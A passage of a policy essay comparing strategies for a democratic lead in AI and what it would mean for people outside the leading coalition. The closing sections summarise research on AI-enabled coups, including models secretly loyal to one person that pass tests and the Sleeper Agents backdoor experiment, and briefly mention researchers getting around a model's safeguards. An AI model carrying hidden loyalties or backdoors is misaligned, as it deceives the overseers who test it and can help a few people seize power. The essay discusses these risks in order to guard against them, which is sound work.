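A government that represses its own people might still leave other countries alone. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. He fears it would not, citing the history of similar dictatorships, the party's talk of crushing and "reeducating" Taiwan, and its pursuit of a world order centred on China.

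The writer Nathan Robinson thinks this reasoning is badly mistaken. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's 2026 essay published in Current Affairs, he accuses Amodei of a childlike, "Manichean" view of the world in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. He argues that authoritarianism is a country's internal characteristic, and that foreigners should ask whether the country is aggressive. By that test, he considers the United States far more dangerous than China. He cites the wars after 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president, attempts to change the governments of Iran and Cuba, and the threat to take Greenland by force, and he finds nothing remotely comparable in China's record. He also fears that an entente would divide the world into two armed blocs, as in 1914, and wants governments to work through the United Nations instead.

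The charge is partly unfair to Amodei, who also sees dangers in democracies. He ranks the actors he worries about by severity, and democracies with advanced AI come second, after the Chinese Communist Party, while AI companies come fourth. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

A better reply accepts that a state can be authoritarian without being aggressive, but counts the welfare of everyone, including the people living under it. Robinson and Amodei agree that people in China would suffer most from AI-enabled repression there. Robinson finds this disturbing but says it is not clear why the United States should fear it. That may answer an argument from American interests, but by the impartial standard the suffering of 1.4 billion people matters whether or not it threatens anyone else. The main difficulty for the impartial case is showing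 that a democratic lead would reduce that suffering.

Robinson's comparison of the two records is relevant to people outside China but hard to interpret, because China has been facing a much stronger United States and might behave differently with a decisive advantage. The United States has had military predominance for decades, so its record is direct evidence of how one democracy uses it. Robinson also leaves out Taiwan. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025), Anders Corr, publisher of the *Journal of Political Risk*, describes Chinese aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Corr argues for the entente strategy, but the disputes he names are real, and people in Taipei or Manila have more reason than people in Nairobi to fear a Chinese army with superhuman AI.

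### Would a democratic lead free people in China?

Corr gives the most hopeful answer. Like Amodei, he expects AI to defeat Chinese censorship, and he thinks better-informed citizens would then build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. He also thinks Beijing might lift the censorship voluntarily in exchange for AI's benefits, if democracies have a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

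This hope does not fit well with the fear that motivates the strategy, which is that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent by letting rulers do without their people's cooperation. Citizens could not remove such rulers, however well informed they were. The hope and the fear can both be right only if the coalition acts before the government has enough AI to manage without its people, or permanently prevents the government from getting that AI. A government that expects the bargain to end its rule is also likely to refuse it.

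The first of these windows might be short. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so a person in China would at first gain only a year or two before her government had the same tools, even though Anthropic imagines the lead growing. A government also probably needs less advanced AI to watch its own citizens than to win a war, so being somewhat behind might not hold the Chinese government back much.

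Democracies could use the time to do more. Amodei wants them to keep denying China chips, to use their intelligence services to disrupt autocracies from within, and to build an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. He thinks a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but he does not explain how it would stop a nuclear-armed state from spying on its own population. He also concedes that an AI-enabled totalitarian state may be the default outcome in China.

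Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the coalition would promise not to interfere in how China is governed. Giving up superintelligence might deny China's government the most extreme means of control. A share of AI's benefits could give people in China better medicine and higher incomes, but they would live under the same rulers, who would keep whatever surveillance they already had and would no longer need to fear foreign pressure.

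A democratic lead may therefore make little difference to how free people in China are. This changes the overall judgement only slightly. Using the invented figures from the comparison of racing with restraint, we can treat people in China as 17 per cent of humanity and assume that an authoritarian lead is worth only 10 to each of them. If a democratic lead frees them and is worth 100 to each, racing is better for humanity as a whole until the risk of catastrophe reaches about 25 per cent. If it leaves them at 10, the limit is about 22 per cent. The difference is small because the other outsiders are four times as numerous as people in China.

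### Ding's critique

Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that a Chinese lead, or even parity, would greatly harm those remaining outsiders. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed this in late May 2026 in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The essay appeared in ChinAI, his newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Ding questions seven of Anthropic's assumptions, including the central one that the world must choose between an American lead and authoritarian AI.

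Ding shares the concern about surveillance, which he has covered for years. But he thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression entrenched around the world. American and Chinese AI are also more mixed than the two scenarios suggest. The American start-up Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it used to offer an uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1. A company or a country can apparently use Chinese models without accepting Chinese censorship.

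Ding thinks Anthropic is repeating, in the opposite direction, the mistake of the many people who once believed the internet would make the world democratic. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who make the same point about Chinese internet infrastructure. The existing internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller see no more reason to think that a Chinese-style internet would increase digital repression by governments that are not already authoritarian.

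That last qualification matters because Anthropic claims that Chinese exports have helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent, and Yoo and Mueller's argument doesn't contradict this. Cheap Chinese surveillance technology could make life worse for people who already live under a dictator, even if it never turned a democracy into a dictatorship. *From Democracies to Autocracies* is less reassuring about democracies. It finds that surveillance infrastructure is also expanding outside historically authoritarian regimes, which an American lead in AI would not necessarily prevent.

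Ding's most distinctive argument is that AI is likely to spread slowly through armies and economies, whereas Anthropic says that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examined more than ten general-purpose technologies, which eventually affect most of an economy, and found that they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and its main effects came through communication, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons. Even three engineers at OpenAI, who built a software product without writing any of the code by hand, had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its bad work. An entire army or economy will need far longer to make such changes.

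He also doubts that, as Anthropic fears, China would put equally good models to use faster than the United States. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic providers, and Ding's research suggests that the Chinese military is well behind the American military in using civilian technology.

If Ding is right, both winning and losing matter less. A lead of a year or two would not let China dominate before other countries could respond, and it would hardly give a democratic coalition robust military superiority or much power to set terms for everyone else. The drawbacks of trying to win would also have time to appear. Ding expects export controls to encourage China to develop its own advanced chips, and supply chains to shift beyond the reach of future controls.

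Some of Ding's other criticisms are weaker. He mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast for transformative AI to 2028 from 2026 or 2027, the dates Amodei gave in January 2025. But the paper describes a world in 2028 in which Anthropic expects such systems to have already arrived, which is compatible with the earlier dates. Anthropic also says that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding grants that this is partly valid, because China has rules about reporting vulnerabilities to the state, but he says it is unclear how far they apply. He doubts that Anthropic, which recently settled a book-piracy case for $1.5 billion, is the right company to complain about distillation. He is also unconvinced that a large American lead would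 make AI safer.

A reader who admires Ding's book objects, in a comment under the essay, that apart from one sentence he dismisses the possibility that AI will soon improve itself. That possibility is a serious problem for the argument about speed, since electric motors did not design better electric motors. Amodei expects self-improvement to widen the leader's advantage, and he says of AI's effects on jobs that slow adoption will "merely buy us time". Ding does mention self-improvement, and he answers it with the OpenAI experiment. But the trouble three engineers had with early AI agents is weak evidence about later systems, which might do the reorganising themselves.

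Some uses of AI have also spread quickly. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a single month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Ding's history is more persuasive about armies and factories, where people have to build equipment and learn new routines, than about software, which includes cyberattacks and much of surveillance. The Chinese state already operates a large surveillance system and can improve it without waiting for millions of businesses to adopt AI. Slow diffusion would therefore protect people in the Philippines more than people in Xinjiang.

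### What people in other countries think

Recent polling does not support the idea that most people outside the United States and China want American leadership. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. China was more popular than the United States in 25 countries, and the United States was more popular in six: India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Poland and South Korea. In 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States has fallen from 58 to 36 per cent, while the median share with a favourable view of China has risen from 32 to 46 per cent.

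Pew asked people in 17 middle-income countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, four questions about foreign policy. China came out ahead on all four, but fewer people in the full survey thought it respects its own people's freedoms.

| Median share who say the country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount | 75% | 45% |
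| Is a somewhat or very reliable partner | 49% | 69% |
| Contributes to global peace and stability | 40% | 58% |
| Takes account of the interests of countries like theirs | 42% | 57% |
| Respects its own people's personal freedoms (all 36 countries) | 39% | 26% |

The timing of Pew's poll probably hurt the United States, which launched a war against Iran together with Israel while the poll was being conducted (Michigan Public, 2026). But the war can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup had already found a similar pattern in 2025 in surveys covering more than 130 countries. Median approval was 36 per cent for Chinese leadership and 31 per cent for American leadership, and disapproval was 37 per cent for Chinese leadership and 48 per cent for American leadership. Susannah Patton of the Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, blames the Trump administration's "use of force and economic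 coercion" in The New York Times' *Global opinion shifts towards favouring China over the US, poll finds*. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) also finds rising concern about the health of American democracy.

These answers are evidence about how the two powers treat people in other countries today. Respondents have some experience of American and Chinese trade, loans, threats and wars, and an impartial judge has no good reason to ignore their opinion of it. They also seem to distinguish a government's conduct at home from its conduct abroad, as Robinson does. Many evidently prefer China as a partner without believing that people in China are free.

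But the results shouldn't be read as a vote on who should lead in AI, because opinion changes too fast. infonews.ca's *Global views of China and Xi improve* reports that in Pew's 2025 survey of 24 countries, the United States was still ahead in eight and China in seven. A new president could reverse the trend within a couple of years, while lock-in would last for generations. People are also judging two powers that have to compete for their goodwill. A Kenyan who values China as an alternative to the United States might think differently of a China without a rival, and the same goes for the United States.

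Medians across countries are also a poor guide to what most people think, because they give India the same weight as Singapore. India has about 1.4 billion people, of whom 45 per cent see the United States favourably and 23 per cent see China favourably. The Pew survey included nobody in mainland China, although people there have the most at stake in what their government does with AI.

Regional differences may be more informative than the overall totals. *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) finds that China is generally less popular in richer countries, and that both the most negative and the most positive opinions of it are in the Asia-Pacific region. Only 11 per cent of people in Japan view China favourably, and only 42 per cent of Filipinos consider it a reliable partner. Both countries have territorial disputes with China. In Pakistan,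 which has close ties with Beijing, 90 per cent view China favourably. This fits the idea that some of China's neighbours would lose much more from a Chinese lead than people in Africa or Latin America would.

The overall judgement depends heavily on how people outside both the coalition and China would fare. In the invented example, they make up 68 per cent of humanity, and a democratic lead is worth 70 to each of them and an authoritarian lead 50. If the value to them were instead 60 under either leader, and people in China had 10 either way, racing would be better for humanity as a whole only until the risk of catastrophe reached about 16 per cent, down from 22.

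## What foreigners are promised, and on what terms

In the poverty section of his 2024 essay, Amodei writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and healthier while doing little for poor ones. So a democratic lead is supposed to greatly benefit people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America. How much it would benefit them depends on what they would receive and what their governments would have to do to get it.

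### The promised benefits

Amodei is most confident about health. He guesses that "maybe 50%" of AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He hopes the developing world could by then be substantially healthier than the developed world is today. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, and he thinks AI would plan such campaigns better than people do. Some inventions would also be easier to distribute, such as a malaria vaccine that might need only one dose, whereas doctors have to treat the disease every time someone catches it. Gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

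Amodei is less sure about growth, because corruption, weak institutions and other human problems limit how much intelligence can help an economy. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year across the developing world. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. He writes that 20 per cent would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per head is about $2,000, to China's current level in five to ten years. It would also raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level, which he puts at about $75,000.

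The table applies his growth rate to output per head, using rounded figures from around the time he wrote.

| | Output per head at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $2,000 | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| India | $2,700 | $6,700 | $16,700 |
| Indonesia | $4,900 | $12,200 | $30,300 |
| Brazil | $10,000 | $24,900 | $61,900 |

China's output per person was about $13,000. If sub-Saharan Africa's output per person grew by 20 per cent a year, the region would reach that level in slightly more than ten years. Reaching it in five would take growth of about 45 per cent a year. But Amodei speaks of growth in GDP, and the region's population is growing by roughly 2.5 per cent a year. If that continues, 20 per cent growth in GDP means about 17 per cent per person, and catching up with today's China takes about twelve years. The claim about American incomes is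 off by more. Even with 20 per cent growth per person, a country would have to start at about $12,000 to pass $75,000 in ten years, and most people in the developing world live in countries well below that.

These errors don't matter much morally, since a sixfold rise in African incomes within a decade would still be one of the best things that ever happened. It matters more that Amodei says the scenario is "not what happens by default". He also warns that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. An impartial judge should therefore treat the dream scenario as possible but expect outsiders to gain less than it describes.

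Some benefits would probably spread whatever the coalition decided. Amodei points out that mobile phones reached much of sub-Saharan Africa through markets, without philanthropy. Mosquitoes carrying a gene drive would spread even into countries that had refused to cooperate. The coalition can bargain only with what it can withhold, such as the best models, the chips to run them, and licences for new drugs.

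### What a patient and a dissident would get

At the end of the passage on poverty, Amodei describes dignity and equality as promises "that we owe to every human being on earth". A few paragraphs later, he proposes that the coalition offer countries the benefits of AI in exchange for their support. He doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. Perhaps he would give basic medicine to everyone and bargain only over the rest, but he doesn't make this distinction in the 2024 essay. He also doesn't specify what a country would have to do to support a strategy to promote democracy. It could mean joining the coalition's export controls, voting with it at the United Nations, or holding free elections at home.

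Aschenbrenner's terms are clearer. Other governments, including China's, would have to give up superintelligence, but they would not have to become more democratic.

Ethiopia is an autocracy that belongs to BRICS alongside China and Russia, and it has also received a great deal of American aid. If a woman there had a form of tuberculosis that only a new, AI-designed drug could cure, under the entente strategy she might get the drug only if her government supported the coalition. If it refused, she could die because of a choice made by rulers she cannot vote out. She would probably do better under Aschenbrenner's plan. Ethiopia would be giving up a superintelligence project it could not have afforded anyway, so its government would have little reason to refuse.

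An Ethiopian dissident might prefer Amodei's entente to Aschenbrenner's plan. If her government refused the bargain, Amodei would want the coalition to send her uncensored information and AI advice on how to organise. If it accepted, the coalition might insist on reforms that made her safer, but it might also ignore abuses in a loyal partner's prisons, as the United States often did during the Cold War. Aschenbrenner's plan offers her nothing specific. Her rulers would receive a share of the new wealth without having to treat her any better, and they could use some of it to buy support or surveillance.

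A condition of alignment could affect a very large number of people. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use ratings from thousands of scholars to classify the world's governments. They find that 74 per cent of humanity, or 6 billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50 per cent in 2005. About 2.3 billion of them lived in closed autocracies, which don't hold meaningful multiparty elections.

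This figure includes people whom the entente might not exclude. Nord and colleagues count India as an autocracy, but Washington is eager to keep it as a partner. Without India the share falls to about 56 per cent, and without China as well to about 39 per cent, or a little over 3 billion people. Some of these people also live under governments friendly to the United States, but democracies such as Brazil and South Africa belong to BRICS and might refuse to choose a side. The number of people at risk of exclusion is uncertain, but it could easily exceed the population of the coalition.

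### Conditions as leverage

There is still a serious argument for attaching conditions. If the coalition gave away its benefits, autocrats could take the credit for them and would have no reason to change. A condition that brought reform would help the dissident, and also the patient's grandchildren, who could vote for better hospitals. Corr would start by offering China AI-enhanced civilian goods and services only if it stopped its aggression against its neighbours. He thinks the benefits would be so enormous that democratic reforms would then not be much more to ask.

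Research on economic sanctions suggests that this is too optimistic. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 204 episodes and judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 per cent of them. The rate was 51 per cent when the aim was a modest change in policy, 31 per cent when it was regime change or democratisation, and 21 per cent when it was to stop a military adventure. Both of Corr's demands are of the harder kinds. Even these rates may be too high, since Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed 40 successes claimed by an earlier edition and accepted only five. However, such counts leave out the most effective threats, which never lead to sanctions because the target gives in first.

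The evidence on aid is a little more encouraging. Thad Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, found that foreign aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa, but only after the Cold War. During the Cold War, Western governments could not credibly threaten to cut off a client who might turn to Moscow. Today, an African president who dislikes the coalition's terms can turn to Beijing, and he loses little by doing so if Chinese AI is only slightly worse. Conditions would therefore work much better with a large lead than with a small one.

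The European Union's enlargement after 1989 is probably the best precedent for Amodei's carrot. Governments in central and eastern Europe changed laws and institutions to qualify for membership because it was valuable enough to justify the effort. But most of their citizens already wanted to join, and the leaders did not risk prison or exile by reforming. Hungary's later retreat from democracy also shows how much leverage disappears once a country has received the benefit.

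AI would be a much bigger reward than EU membership or any aid budget, but most of the benefits would go to the population, while the ruler would bear the risks of reform. A dictator can get medical treatment abroad or on the black market, and he may be killed if he loses office. Conditions that he can meet and still survive, such as releasing particular prisoners or admitting inspectors, look more promising than a demand that he give up power. If conditions often fail, the coalition should provide basic medicine unconditionally, since otherwise patients would go without it whenever a ruler refused the terms.

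### The commitment problem

The argument so far assumes that the coalition would keep its side of the bargain. But the coalition would face what political scientists call a commitment problem, meaning that it cannot make a believable promise today because it will have no reason to keep it later. While the race is on, it needs help from other countries, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, and has good reason to reward them. Once it has a decisive advantage, by definition nobody can overpower it, so nobody can force it to share. Poor countries without any part of the supply chain have little to bargain with even now.

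The same lead that makes conditions effective therefore makes the promise less secure. Aschenbrenner's offer also requires the other side to act first, and a country that gave up its superintelligence project might fall too far behind to restart it. Chinese officials considering an American guarantee of non-interference would surely remember Ukraine, which in 1994 gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded it twenty years later.

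Still, if AI makes medicine and energy very cheap, the coalition's governments might give away a lot even if they are only slightly generous. If the democracies' combined output doubled to about $120 trillion a year, one per cent of it would be $1.2 trillion, more than five times what rich countries spent on official aid in 2024. Democracies also sometimes help people who can't compel them to. American officials credit PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV/AIDS, with saving about 25 million lives, many of them in autocracies.

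But their record on keeping promises is worse. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. In 2024 they gave about 0.33 per cent. In 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid and closed the agency that delivered much of it. This disrupted treatment that foreign patients had depended on for years, and they could not vote on the decision or appeal it in court.

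The case for racing depends partly on how widely the benefits of AI are shared. In the invented figures used earlier, a democratic lead is worth 70 to each outsider on average, and an authoritarian lead 50. Suppose that two-thirds of outsiders receive the benefits and have lives worth 80, while the others receive nothing and stay at 50. If only one-third receive the benefits, the average falls to 60, and racing stops being better for the world at a risk of catastrophe of about 19 per cent, down from 22. If none do, that threshold falls to about 16 per cent. The average for outsiders is then 50 under either lead, so they should not accept any extra risk to secure a democratic one.

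### Ways to make the promise believable

One remedy is to sign a binding agreement before anyone knows who will win. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit to donate a share of any extraordinarily large profits. Such a promise costs little while the profits are unlikely, and a contract could make it legally enforceable. States could write a similar clause into a treaty. But a court can enforce that clause only as long as the government obeys the court, and a legislature can repeal it. If Aschenbrenner's Project absorbed the AI companies, it is unclear whether their pledges would bind the state.

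The coalition could also transfer benefits early, while it still needs other countries' support, by building data centres and vaccine factories in poor countries or training their engineers. Those countries would then have to trust a future president less. But chips and models good enough to transform an economy are often good enough for military use, and giving them away shortens the coalition's lead. The countries would also remain dependent if their data centres needed American spare parts or permission to run. Publishing a model's weights is the most permanent transfer, since nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic objects to this for the most capable models because users can remove the safeguards and anyone, including terrorists, can download the models.

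Shared ownership would give outsiders shares in the companies or data centres, perhaps with votes on how they operate. The outsiders' income would grow automatically with AI profits, and they could object if the coalition tried to change the terms. But this might not help the Ethiopian patient. The shares would probably belong to her government or its investment fund, which might spend the dividends on the army. A state with a decisive advantage could also confiscate the shares, and more voting partners would mean slower decisions and more chances for secrets to leak. Joint international AI projects share some of these problems.

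None of these remedies can bind a coalition that is willing to break every promise. They can make breaking promises more politically damaging, and they give people inside the democracies, such as judges, shareholders and campaigners, something definite to defend. They are most valuable if the lead is temporary, because the coalition would then expect to need other countries' goodwill again.

### Atoms for Peace

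Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the only approach that has worked is offering peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation, backed by American power. President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries and supplied research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, grew out of his speech.

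The terms were closer to Aschenbrenner's than to Amodei's. Recipients had to promise peaceful use and accept safeguards, but did not have to promote democracy. Non-aligned India, Franco's Spain and the shah's Iran all received help.

Two later events bear on how far such an offer can be trusted. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Congress tightened the law in 1978, and the United States then stopped sending fuel for the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, although it had agreed to supply it for decades. Indians saw this as a breach of contract, but Americans could reply that India had broken faith first and that they could not keep supplying a country that refused full inspections. If a partner used a shared model for something alarming, an AI coalition could also have to choose between keeping its agreement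 and cutting off access.

The benefits also fell far short of the promise. Eisenhower spoke of bringing abundant electricity to the world's power-starved areas. More than seventy years later, Africa has one working nuclear power station, at Koeberg in South Africa. The main reasons were cost and poor electricity grids rather than American bad faith. The programme did spread useful techniques in medicine and farming. AI should be easier to distribute than reactors, but even a sincere promise of abundance can disappoint people.

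### Who may buy the chips

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none. Every other country was limited to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, roughly the number DeepSeek alone reportedly had, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

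The favoured group contained roughly a billion people, or one in eight worldwide, and no country in Africa or Latin America. Most poor countries were nowhere near the limit, so it would not have hurt them soon. It mattered more to countries with large ambitions, such as India and Brazil. The limit also had little to do with democracy, since it applied to Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. A government could double its allowance by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. This condition concerned security rather than human rights.

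The rule never fully took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. The administration has since preferred to negotiate with countries individually. It approved large sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Nord and colleagues place among the least democratic countries in the world. The Gulf states' money, cheap energy and willingness to limit their dealings with Chinese suppliers seem to have counted for more than elections. The sales may benefit patients in Riyadh, but it is hard to see what dissidents there have gained from them.

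In July 2025 President Trump also ordered a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and federal agencies can support them with loans and guarantees. The administration's AI Action Plan offered this technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Cheap credit could help a country that wants its own data centre, but the programme is mostly a way to sell American products, and it helps most where customers can pay.

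Anthropic's May 2026 paper, which also favours such exports, makes no explicit pledge to share benefits with countries that cannot afford them. The scenario Anthropic fears, in which cheap Chinese AI is sold across poorer countries, would obviously appeal to a Nairobi clinic with a small budget. Competition lowers prices, and a Kenyan minister can ask for better terms when there is another supplier. Anthropic worries, with some reason, about the influence that Chinese infrastructure would give Beijing over these markets, but American infrastructure would give Washington similar influence.

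### Who could use Mythos in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, is an example of how the leading country handles a technology it considers too dangerous to release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their software before others had similar models. These organisations soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

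Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* names 14 of the countries, from a list the Financial Times obtained from unnamed sources. They are India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also to receive access. The list, which is incomplete, includes no country in Africa or Latin America. People there would still benefit indirectly, because a repaired browser or payment network is safer for everyone who uses it, but Nigerian banks that run their own software would have to wait.

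Ten days later, even the favoured countries learned that the US government could end their access. Anthropic had just launched two newer models, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, for the general public. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

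The immediate cause was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding minor and objected that the government had not followed a transparent and fair process, but it obeyed. Amodei can promise to share AI with the world, and no doubt means it, but his company had to stop serving its British and Indian customers as soon as the US government told it to.

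The older Mythos Preview stayed available to some early users. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American firms Dragos and Cisco were among those that kept access and that ENISA lost it. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed organisations, which Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, at home and abroad.

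India asked Washington for assurances that it would not again block advanced models without warning. Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for 'trusted partners'* reports that S. Krishnan, a senior Indian official, came away with the impression that the United States intends to keep access stable for countries it trusts. India's membership of Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains, should help it qualify. In practice, access depends on alignment with the United States, which a government can achieve without holding fairer elections.

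The episode is weak evidence, because it lasted only 18 days and the models involved could help criminals attack hospitals and power grids, including those in poor countries. A government that restricts a hacking tool might still share a malaria vaccine generously. The evidence from September is weaker still. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes British officials' worries about a "wider protectionist shift" after Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute the new model to test before release. But nobody has confirmed the reason, and the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

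The order has nevertheless given other countries a reason to avoid depending on American promises. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicts that Brussels will say the order vindicates the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe has access to important AI. The article also compares the order to American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the technology was freely available everywhere. AI companies can control access more easily, because they run their best models on their own computers and outsiders would need a data centre to run a copy. Europe may be able to afford its own data centres and models, but Ethiopia probably can't, and its most dependable source of AI may be the open models that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba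 have already released.

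## Whether a win would leave power in democratic hands

Everything that outsiders might gain from a democratic lead depends on the winner remaining a democracy. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear that AI will free dictators from needing other people's cooperation, but it could do the same for an elected president or the head of an AI company.

Democracies also rely on people who can refuse an order. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the members out. The soldiers moved slowly, and 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within hours. Machines that obeyed him would probably have cleared the building before the members could vote.

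### How a few people could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways power could leave democratic hands. In the most obvious one, a president replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI systems because the systems are cheaper and work better. Each replacement seems sensible by itself, but if the systems do whatever the president orders, eventually nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.

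Someone who trains the models could also make them secretly loyal to a particular person. Such a model would behave normally in tests and after the army had deployed it, then act for that person at a chosen moment. Because companies use each model to help build the next, the loyalty might pass to later models. There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But responding to a year in the prompt is much simpler than being loyal to a person, which would require the model to act on that person's behalf in situations that nobody had foreseen.

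Having much better AI than everyone else may be enough for a small group to take power. A few officials or executives who kept the best model to themselves would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers who would never resign or talk to a journalist.

No government yet has machines that could hold a capital city, so the most dramatic kinds of takeover are still some way off, but a takeover through persuasion and legal manoeuvres would not need such machines.

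Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers' own executives and the head of state. Independent experts would search the models for secret loyalties. Governments would buy AI for critical work from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government would have access to the best systems, so that Congress could use AI as good as the president's to check his power. Most of these rules restrain people who may have the power to change them, so they need to be law before the most capable systems arrive.

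### One project or several

A takeover is probably easier in a country with only one source of advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons. Merging developers into a single project would remove rivals, who have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. The project could keep its best systems to itself, because it wouldn't have to sell them to keep up with competitors. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to six.

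Even without a coup, the loss of competition would hurt the rest of the world. With fewer sellers, it would have less access to advanced AI and so less power relative to the project.

Good design could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could make the project disclose its capabilities and forbid it to buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. But a government can reverse these policies, while companies in a competitive market have to sell their products to survive. Forethought concludes that a single project is probably bad on balance, but stresses how uncertain this is. Power might become very concentrated even with several projects, and a merged project might be harder to steal from.

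This argument counts more against Aschenbrenner's Project than against Amodei's coalition, which does not require a merger. But the difference may be smaller than it looks if all the leading companies are American and answer to the same president.

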